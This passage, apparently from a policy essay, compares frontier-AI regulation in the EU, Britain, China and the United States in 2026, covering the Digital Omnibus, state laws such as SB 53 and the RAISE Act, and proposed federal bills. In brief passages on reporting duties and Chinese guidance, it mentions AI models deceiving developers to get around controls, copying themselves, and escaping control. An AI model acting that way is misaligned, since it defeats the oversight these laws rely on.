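The Commission also struggles to find out about AI incidents. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said in November that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports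 that it asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had not announced any breach or fine. Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three policy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

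### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
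| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The EU thus delayed its main AI rules against discrimination, a harm researchers have measured, but kept the duties on systemic risk in place. If a biased program rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection, but not the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that even after those rules start, they will cover a high-risk system already on sale only if its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private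 employers without meeting the new requirements.

The delay to the high-risk rules does not prove that legislators care more about catastrophe than about present harms. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the law's stated reasons, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The high-risk rules apply to many companies, and each of the 27 member states needs its own authorities to enforce them. The systemic-risk duties apply to far fewer developers under a single office, and the Code was already available.

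The Omnibus also addressed a present harm: since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than double the maximum fine for neglecting a systemic risk.

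The ban illustrates the necessity step. Developers may still build image generators, but they may not sell one that is meant for such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A ban on all realistic image generators might protect victims slightly better, but it would take a useful tool from everyone else.

### Whether the tiers fit the risks

The AI Act borrows its method from EU product-safety law, under which a company usually checks its own product against legal requirements before selling it. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, also relies on the company at first, but its data requirements rise with the tonnage of a substance, whereas the AI Act's tiers depend on what a system is for. The Act's systemic-risk duties are closer to REACH because they apply to the model itself and use training compute as a threshold, much as REACH uses tonnage. When the authorities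 want to restrict a chemical under REACH, one expert committee examines the costs and benefits. The Commission must also consider benefits when it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, but only as one of many factors.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the tiers are static because a system's tier depends mainly on its field of use, not on the circumstances in which people use it. They would consider the source of the danger, who is exposed, how vulnerable those people are, which protections already exist, and how these factors interact. For example, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime may rate some groups unfairly if its training data are poor, and a judge is less likely to notice if its workings are also opaque. The same program might therefore belong in a higher tier in one court than in another.

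Novelli and colleagues would then use Alexy's formula to check whether a tier's duties are disproportionate in that case. They concede that this could complicate the law and discourage investment at first. A company would also find it harder to know its duties in advance, and authorities in different countries might judge the same product differently.

They were writing about drafts of the Act. The final version allows some case-by-case judgement. A company can exempt a system in a listed field, such as a tool that only finds duplicate records, but it has to make and document the case that the system poses no significant risk. The Act also gives little guidance on weighing a system's benefits against its risks. European law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept some risk if the benefit to patients outweighs it, but it is unclear whether the AI Act would allow the same for a diagnostic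 program that is very accurate but impossible to explain.

The Court of Justice would probably uphold the Act, because it reviews the EU's own laws leniently. On a stricter reading of the three-step test, the high-risk tier is weakest at the necessity step, because it can impose full duties on systems that need only light ones. The systemic-risk duties are easier to justify as necessary, because reckless developers could ignore a voluntary scheme. They also cost large developers relatively little. They are weakest at the suitability step, because rules against loss of control achieve much less if they don't cover the internal tests in which the largest known break-in began.

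### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which promised "proportionate" rules and no new law at first. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The government reasoned that risk depends on use, so a chatbot that sorts customer complaints for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as one that helps diagnose patients.

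This approach avoids fixed tiers, but it works poorly for a frontier model. The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic chatbot, but no regulator is responsible for the underlying model before anyone puts it to a particular use. The government accepted in February 2024 that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules, but wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

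That same month a House of Lords committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee expected the most immediate harm to come from AI making existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. It thought a catastrophe with thousands of British deaths was unlikely within three years, but did not rule it out. It thought a threat to human existence would almost certainly not arise in that time, and warned that such fears should not distract the government from nearer risks and AI's benefits.

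By December 2026, with most of the three years gone, no AI disaster on that scale had become public, and British officials were reporting a marked rise in AI-driven cyberattacks. The committee's ranking has held up well so far. But the committee still wanted compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models to address catastrophic risk, because relying on voluntary promises from a few companies could leave the government unable to respond if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly.

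Britain relies on voluntary testing of AI models. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and developers give it access to their models by agreement. No statute lets it demand access to a model, delay a release or order a fix. Even so, its testing has produced some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Developers that cooperate get expert testing and government goodwill, but they can withdraw, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to do so.

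In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's testers therefore concentrate on severe harms, many of which have not yet occurred, while Britain's binding rules mostly address present harms. In 2025, for instance, Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, including with AI.

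The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not passed them by September 2026. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights.

Britain's approach to frontier models passes the three-step test easily, because a voluntary scheme restricts hardly anyone. But human rights law also requires governments to provide a minimum level of protection. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish dump in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities that it could happen. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments also bind Britain, held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. A government that has been told of a specific, serious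 danger can break the law by doing too little. The danger at the dump was much better understood than most of those from AI, so the judgment would be hard to apply to an epidemic that a model might one day help to cause. It would be easier to apply if government testers found a specific weakness that endangered hospitals, and officials ignored it.

### China's rules for each type of service

China has written separate rules for different AI services, usually soon after each service became popular. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover the programs that choose which videos people see or which orders a delivery rider gets. Two years earlier, a magazine investigation had reported that delivery apps set deadlines so tight that riders ran red lights. The rules require platforms to protect workers' rights when they assign orders, and they restrict unfair price differences between customers.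 Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, and rules on chatbots followed that August.

These rules mostly address present harms, but those harms include political speech the government dislikes. The chatbot rules forbid discrimination and violations of privacy. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

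China's newest rules of this kind took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate human personality and emotional relationships. A December 2025 draft would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It also called for a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month. A threshold based on user numbers makes sense for harm to lonely or vulnerable people, but it would miss a dangerous model with few customers.

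China's rules vary widely in how well they meet the three-step test. Protecting children and suicidal people is a legitimate aim, and a reminder after two hours is much milder than a ban. The political rules fail before the first step, because European courts would not accept the suppression of peaceful criticism as a legitimate aim. China's assessments are also a doubtful model for other countries, because they may delay a chatbot's approval for months over what it might write about the government, without making anyone safer.

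Chinese officials take frontier risks seriously on paper. The 2024 technical document advises developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no passing standard for these dangers. The nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI and that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks without giving frontier developers specific duties.

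The chatbot rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Europe's research exemption leaves a similar gap, although the Commission is at least trying to find an argument for closing it. The Chinese rules described here require a developer to test its chatbot's answers about politics before public release, but not to test whether the model can break into a computer network.

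## How the United States has weighed present and speculative risks

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. Since 2023 its presidents, governors and state legislators have decided case by case how much evidence of danger they need before restricting AI. Of these officials, Governor Gavin Newsom of California explained his decision most fully, when he vetoed a bill in September 2024.

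### California's veto

The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked developers every year.

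Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when someone used it for a basic task, while a small specialised model might be more dangerous and escape the rules. He feared this would give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that small models can be dangerous, and some biological design tools may already be examples. But legislators could have added a lower threshold for such models, as President Biden's 2023 order did, so the bill's failure to cover them is a weak reason to exempt large models.

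Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. The British white paper and the EU's high-risk tier also regulate AI according to how people use it. This approach works well for discrimination, because regulators can identify in advance the personnel offices where a biased hiring program would do damage, but it works badly for weapons, because someone who wants to make one won't use the model in a setting regulators have marked as high-risk.

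His third reason was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. His objection was reasonable at the time, because the experiments by RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant help from AI with biological attacks, and the break-ins of 2026 had not yet happened. The same objection to a bill on cyberattacks would be much harder to make today.

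### What three states now require

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. In between, he had received the California Report, which recommended disclosure and outside evaluation. The law, reproduced in Georgetown University's AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the compute threshold he had criticised. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents, so a threshold that catches some harmless models does less damage than it would have under SB 1047.

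New York and Illinois have since copied much of the law. All three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments of text would just exceed it. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

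| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing required before a large developer may operate | None | Statement of ownership and contacts | Statement of ownership and contacts |
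| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Like the other two laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The act does not require that any of this has happened before.

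The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that is available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore point out that a library has the same instructions, but not that a rival's chatbot would give them. This keeps companies from measuring their risk against one another and letting the total rise. However, the exclusion covers only information, so it provides no baseline for measuring the added risk from a model that carries out an attack itself.

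The reporting duties are weaker. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so these laws might not have required a report unless OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. The three states have left out most near misses, although aviation regulators learn a great deal from such events.

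The American laws are stricter about unreleased models than the European and Chinese rules, which largely exempt them. Large developers in all three states must assess the risks of using a model internally and send officials a summary, normally every three months. Officials would hear about a dangerous model before its release, but neither California's law nor New York's lets them stop the developer from using it.

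The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registering a business than to licensing a nuclear reactor, because the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but does not cover the model's safety. A developer that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office that handles these statements can also write new reporting rules, which makes the law easier to update.

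New York's legislators had wanted a stricter law. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the version awaiting the governor's signature would have banned the release of "high-risk models". A political fund backed by AI investors and executives, which had raised more than $100 million, spent heavily against the bill's sponsor and argued that such laws would slow American progress and help China. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

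Illinois restored the audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and note-taking. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. Under Seveso III, by contrast, inspectors can find a chemical site's precautions inadequate even if the operator has followed its own plan.

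The penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, far below the maximum in the EU. Bad publicity may worry these companies more.

The three state laws on catastrophic risks share most of their wording, so companies' frequent complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker in this area. A developer that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit will have met most of what the other two states require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

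### State laws on harms already happening

If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the three frontier laws would not treat this as a catastrophe, because they define one by the number of victims in a single incident. Other state laws deal with such harms. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the subjects of bills that states were considering.

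Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has similar rules on suicidal users and regular reminders.

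Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, discipline or dismissal. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

These laws have no compute threshold and usually apply to small companies as well as large ones. They also prohibit certain product behaviors and decisions, while the frontier laws mostly require developers to write down and publish information. The states have set substantive limits where people have already suffered harm, and have required information where the harm is still uncertain. This is close to Sunstein's idea of matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The weakness of the states' approach is that the frontier laws do not specify what happens if the information is alarming.

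Newsom has vetoed some bills despite evidence of present harm. In October 2025 he vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots because he thought it might keep minors from using them at all. He also vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, objecting that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools. His main objection resembled his objection to SB 1047, that the bill burdened uses that posed little danger. In terms of the three-step test, he thought each bill failed on necessity.

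### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, which Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes as a sign that he wanted a lighter approach. His AI Action Plan promised the industry freedom from "bureaucratic red tape", as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) notes.

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI where the federal government has not. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). Two earlier attempts in Congress had failed. According to the Associated Press, the March framework's aims include protecting children, limiting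 electricity costs, respecting copyright and preventing censorship. Most of these aims concern harms that people already complain about, and none concerns catastrophic risks.

The administration gave more weight to severe harm in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary government reviews of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The focus on cyberattacks fits the evidence, which is much stronger for them than for biological weapons or permanent loss of control. But the reviews could miss a model that is dangerous for some other reason.

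The order is milder than officials had planned. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft asked for access to a model 90 days before release, and that the final version reduced this to 30. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that even the May draft had ruled out compulsory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the scheme to an "FDA for AI". According to CBS News, Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

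On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Associated Press reports that it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has called this approach "self-policing". Unlike the nuclear industry's peer reviews, the accord is not backed by a regulator, so a company that ignores its promises risks mainly its reputation.

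### Secret criteria and a sudden suspension

The government has not published the rules for the June reviews. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the government most. But without knowing the rules, companies can't tell whether their next models will need a review, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests detect real dangers.

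De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. She suggests basing the process on export controls. The government has long published the encryption strengths and processor speeds that require a licence, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and keep the test questions classified. Abilities are harder to quantify than encryption key length, but even a description in words would help developers plan.

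De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a legal power and gave its reasons. Release by default is inevitable in a voluntary scheme, but in a compulsory one it would repeat the mistake Congress has already corrected in drug and chemical law. An agency that needs longer should be able to extend the review if it justifies the extension.

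The public learns little from these reviews. De Mooy writes that shortly after the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. Britain's AI Security Institute published detailed results for GPT-6 Astra, including the limits of its test, so officials can evidently inform the public without releasing instructions for an attack. The government has approved about 100 organisations to use some models early, but De Mooy notes that it has not said how it chose them.

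The voluntary scheme would easily pass the necessity step if companies were really free to refuse. De Mooy suspects they cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. The government gave them reason to think so in June 2026, when it used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for 19 days.

An emergency order can be proportionate, since officials with good evidence that a model is about to help someone attack a power grid shouldn't have to wait for a new law. But nobody outside the government could judge whether the Anthropic case met that description. European law allows a state to require prior permission only under objective criteria that firms can know in advance, and Anthropic's customers had no such criteria. Universities, hospitals and banks learned without warning that officials could switch off a product they relied on, and they did not know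 what Anthropic would have to do to restore it.

The FAA also acts suddenly in an emergency, but it has to give its reasons. When it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its published order cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking. Export controls offer less protection because Congress has exempted most decisions under them from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies. The suspension may still have been justified, but without stated reasons, a court or legislator cannot compare it with a gentler measure, such as limiting the models to approved customers, so no one can show that it was necessary.

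### The administration's reasons for restraint

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump also sees the industry as essential to competition with China and to the American stock market. These interests are legitimate, but they are a much stronger argument against a long pause by the United States alone than against a 30-day test or a duty to report incidents.

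Trump's second reason is that existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports. If he were right, new rules would be unnecessary. The June suspension partly supports him because it showed that the government can stop a model. But it also showed that the existing powers are crude, and prosecution after a disaster cannot undo the harm.

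He has also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Nobody has shown that such a takeover is likely, but the case for most of the proposed rules does not depend on one, since cyberattacks or an epidemic could also kill many people.

### Who could stop a model under the bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties want binding rules for frontier models, but their proposals would give the government very different powers. Most of those discussed here are milder than Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligence or the November 2026 framework that would put federal examiners inside AI companies.

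The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a senior post in the Commerce Department for AI security. The official in that post would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

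Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. Reuters reported in September that it might let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. This would put part of the burden of proof on the developer, as Seveso III does for chemical sites. But the negotiators had apparently not settled what "reasonable" means, and AI has few established practices to judge a developer against. They were also discussing whether the government should have to go to a federal court to block a release.

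Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 relies more on standards. MeriTalk reports that a federal standards institute would write safety rules for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify compliance before release. The framework also calls for human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It therefore addresses both present and speculative harms, unlike the state frontier laws. Another Democrat, Mark Warner, has introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two colleagues, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

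Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only if the Commerce Department requested it and the model posed an imminent risk of great harm. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that evaluators registered with the department would examine developers periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft uses the same threshold for harm as the state laws, but to decide when the government may intervene rather than which risks a developer must assess. The draft also lists fewer dangers than the state laws, including biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones.

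| Proposal or regulator | Who can stop the product | What they need to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Possibly a federal court, at the government's request | Not settled |
| Cantwell framework | Depends on whether a failed audit blocks release | Failure to meet federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
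| FAA | The agency | Before approval, nothing, since the manufacturer must prove safety; afterwards, an unsafe condition |
| FDA | The agency | Before approval, nothing, since the company must prove safety and effectiveness; afterwards, evidence that the drug is unsafe or ineffective |

Aviation and drug law keep a new product off the market until its maker has justified its release. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would do the same for AI models. Cantwell's framework would come closest if it barred developers from releasing models that failed their audits.

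The word "imminent" makes a large difference. American drug law has a similar test, but only for an emergency power. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard, and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In less urgent cases, the FDA can withdraw a drug after a hearing without showing that the hazard is imminent.

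Suppose evaluators conclude that a model adds one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, a risk well above HSE's limit for major industrial accidents. The added chance in any one month is only about one in 12,000. A judge could hardly call that imminent, so under Anthropic's draft the model would probably stay in use. The imminence test works much better for an AI agent that is already attacking hospitals than for a danger that builds up slowly. It also works badly for models with published weights, because a court order can't recall the copies once the danger is imminent.

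Requiring a judge is easier to defend because a court can act within days in an emergency, its reasons are usually public, and a president would find it harder to use the power against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has particular cause to want this protection because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and suspended its models in June. Anthropic's draft would apparently rule out another order like the June suspension.

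It might be better to keep the judge but let officials ask for milder measures on weaker evidence, such as requiring more tests or limiting a model to customers the developer has checked. The FRONTIER Act allows the commerce secretary to restrict development as well as suspend it, but both require the same imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

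The proposals also differ over state law. The Senate negotiators have discussed blocking states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Whether its draft is strong enough to justify replacing state laws depends largely on how often courts would find a risk imminent. If they almost never did, the federal power would mainly serve as a deterrent.

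### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, but they still can't pass an AI law alone. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains that they lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill, and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. His executive orders on AI, including the one against state laws, remain in force.

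The first change will probably be closer scrutiny by Congress. Committee chairs can demand documents and call company executives to testify. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask how developers test models and whether staff changes have weakened the Commerce Department's testing centre. This could make public some of the evidence withheld in the secret reviews. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). That deadline is shorter than most under the state laws, but the request is not binding.

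Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which should help her framework. Trahan has also drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Unlike the frontier laws, it could help victims of ordinary harms as well as catastrophes. According to the National Law Review, bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and export controls on chips have the best chance of passing. If so, Congress may act first on a harm that is already happening and leave the disagreement over frontier models unresolved.

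Public opinion favours some action. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But in early December legislators still had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain or whether it should replace state laws. Congressional Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, so Congress is now less likely to override the state laws. From 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois.
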